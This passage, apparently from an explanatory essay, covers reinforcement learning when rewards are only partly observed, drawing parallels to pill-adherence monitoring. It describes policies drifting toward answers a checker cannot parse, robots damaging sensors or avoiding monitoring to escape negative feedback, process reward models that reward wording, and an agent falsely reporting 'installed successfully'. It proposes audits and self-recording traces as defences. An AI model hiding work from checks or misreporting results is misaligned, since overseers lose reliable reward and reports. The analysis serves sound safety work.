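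If the agent can never observe some reward, no amount of exploration is sure to reveal the best policy. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that first tries to observe every reward it can, then treats any it still hasn't seen as the lowest possible. In their illustration, going up leads to gold bars, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. It learns to avoid going left, even if the treasure is there. This protects against the worst case, but the agent still gives up the unobserved route, as it would if the reward signal penalized whatever the sensor couldn't see.

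Another approach is to predict the missing rewards. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, simulated a robot that earns a point for watering a dry plant and loses one for watering a wet plant. They trained a neural network on the rewards the robot could observe and used it to predict the rest. The robot learned nearly optimal behavior in some settings where the original theory does not guarantee a solution. Counting unobserved rewards as zero, or ignoring the attempts that produced them, could lead to worse policies.

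Predicting the reward works when an unmonitored situation resembles a monitored one in the ways that affect reward. A robot that has only been rewarded for watering houseplants that needed it might overwater a cactus. Mohammedalamen and Bowling reduce this risk by training several predictors and optimizing the policy for the most pessimistic of them, which makes the policy cautious where the predictors disagree.

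These methods assume that the monitor is truthful, meaning that it shows either the real reward or nothing. Kazemipour and colleagues explicitly rule out a monitor that always returns zero. The statin program's server violated the truthfulness assumption whenever it recorded "nonadherent" for a pill taken from another container. Before any of these methods could help, someone would have to distinguish doses the patient skipped from doses the sensor didn't detect.

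### How a learner can drift out of sight

Leaving attempts out of training creates its own incentive. Suppose a model attempts a hard question eight times, and the checker accepts one answer, rejects six wrong ones and can't parse the last. Among the seven answers with a verdict, the accepted one has an advantage of +2.45 and each wrong one has −0.41. Leaving out the unparsed answer has the same effect as giving it an advantage of zero.

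Training therefore moves probability away from wrong answers, and some of it can go to answers that the checker can't parse. On questions the model rarely solves, an unreadable answer does better than a readable mistake. The policy can drift toward unreadable answers without any representation of the checker, because those answers lose less probability. Parisi and colleagues warn of the same problem in robots, which should not learn to escape negative feedback by damaging sensors or avoiding monitoring.

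Giving unrecorded attempts a fixed reward doesn't solve the problem. If the reward is 0.5, an agent gets more reward by avoiding the sensor on any route where its recorded success rate is below 50%. If the reward is zero, the agent has no incentive to hide, but valid work that the sensor misses again gets no reward.

Random audits can remove the incentive to hide work without penalizing valid hidden work. If experts grade one in ten of the attempts without a verdict and count each result ten times, the average reward for hidden work equals its true success rate. This makes the reward noisier, because a few grades carry a lot of weight. A developer who can't afford audits should at least track the share of attempts without a verdict and read some of them if that share rises.

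### Rewarding the result instead of the steps

Paying for an outcome, as the second Pennsylvania trial did with cholesterol, lets people choose how to achieve it but delays the reward. An outcome can also be too rare to learn from. Suppose an AI agent has to complete 20 steps and gets each one right 80% of the time. It finishes the whole task on about 1.2% of attempts, so 91% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, and GRPO would learn nothing from them. If the agent got each step right 90% of the time, the share of groups with no success would fall to 35%.

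Process reward models fill the gap by scoring individual steps, but this brings back a sensor that may favor some routes over others. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained with such a model that lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its responses. The reward model had been rewarding the wording as well as the reasoning. In another experiment, a small model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% when a process reward model supplied the reward for the whole answer.

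Outcome rewards can also have blind spots. For example, a mathematics checker that judges only the final answer may reject 12/36 when the reference is 1/3. *FAPO*, a paper on flawed reasoning in RLVR, points out that such checkers also make the opposite error, giving guesses and solutions with skipped steps the same reward as sound ones. These flawed successes helped models improve quickly early in training but also taught them unreliable habits. That is a problem if the user needs a proof, but may not be if they need only the answer.

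### Making the valid route visible

The last option is to change the work so that the sensor can register it. For an AI system, this can be as simple as stating the required format, as the repaired SWE-Bench Pro task about application names does.

A format requirement is worth imposing if it lowers accuracy less than switching routes would. Suppose developers ask the policy to write route B's answers in a notation the checker can parse, which raises B's sensitivity from 30% to 95%. If the conversion introduces mistakes and lowers B's true success from 90% to 80%, its recorded success is 0.76, well above A's 0.57. Compared with a perfect checker, the requirement lowers accuracy by ten points, while letting training shift to A would lower it by thirty. If the conversion reduced B's true success to 60%, B would have no advantage over A.

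The reward should require the correct format, but the format alone should not earn it. When Zhu and Kang rewarded any response that contained a boxed answer, right or wrong, the model performed much worse than one trained on correct references.

People can make their work visible by logging it, but a call that takes one minute a day adds up to nearly three hours over a 168-dose course of tuberculosis treatment. People also get tired of logging, as the Indian patients seem to have done, and the logging itself then becomes a source of missed doses.

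The trace is safer when it comes from the work itself rather than a separate report. An installer that records its own success gives better evidence than an agent that writes "installed successfully", because the agent can write that whether or not the installation worked. Similarly, a pillbox with a sensor in each compartment would let a patient keep her Sunday routine without a daily call, though it would still have the other blind spots of an electronic pillbox.

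Programs can also limit the burden by asking for extra evidence only where the sensor has a blind spot. Patients who already use the monitored bottle don't need to do anything more. A patient who prefers her own box could send a photograph of the empty compartments once a week, which is one extra task instead of seven. The program should require the photographs only if they could change a decision about her treatment or payment.
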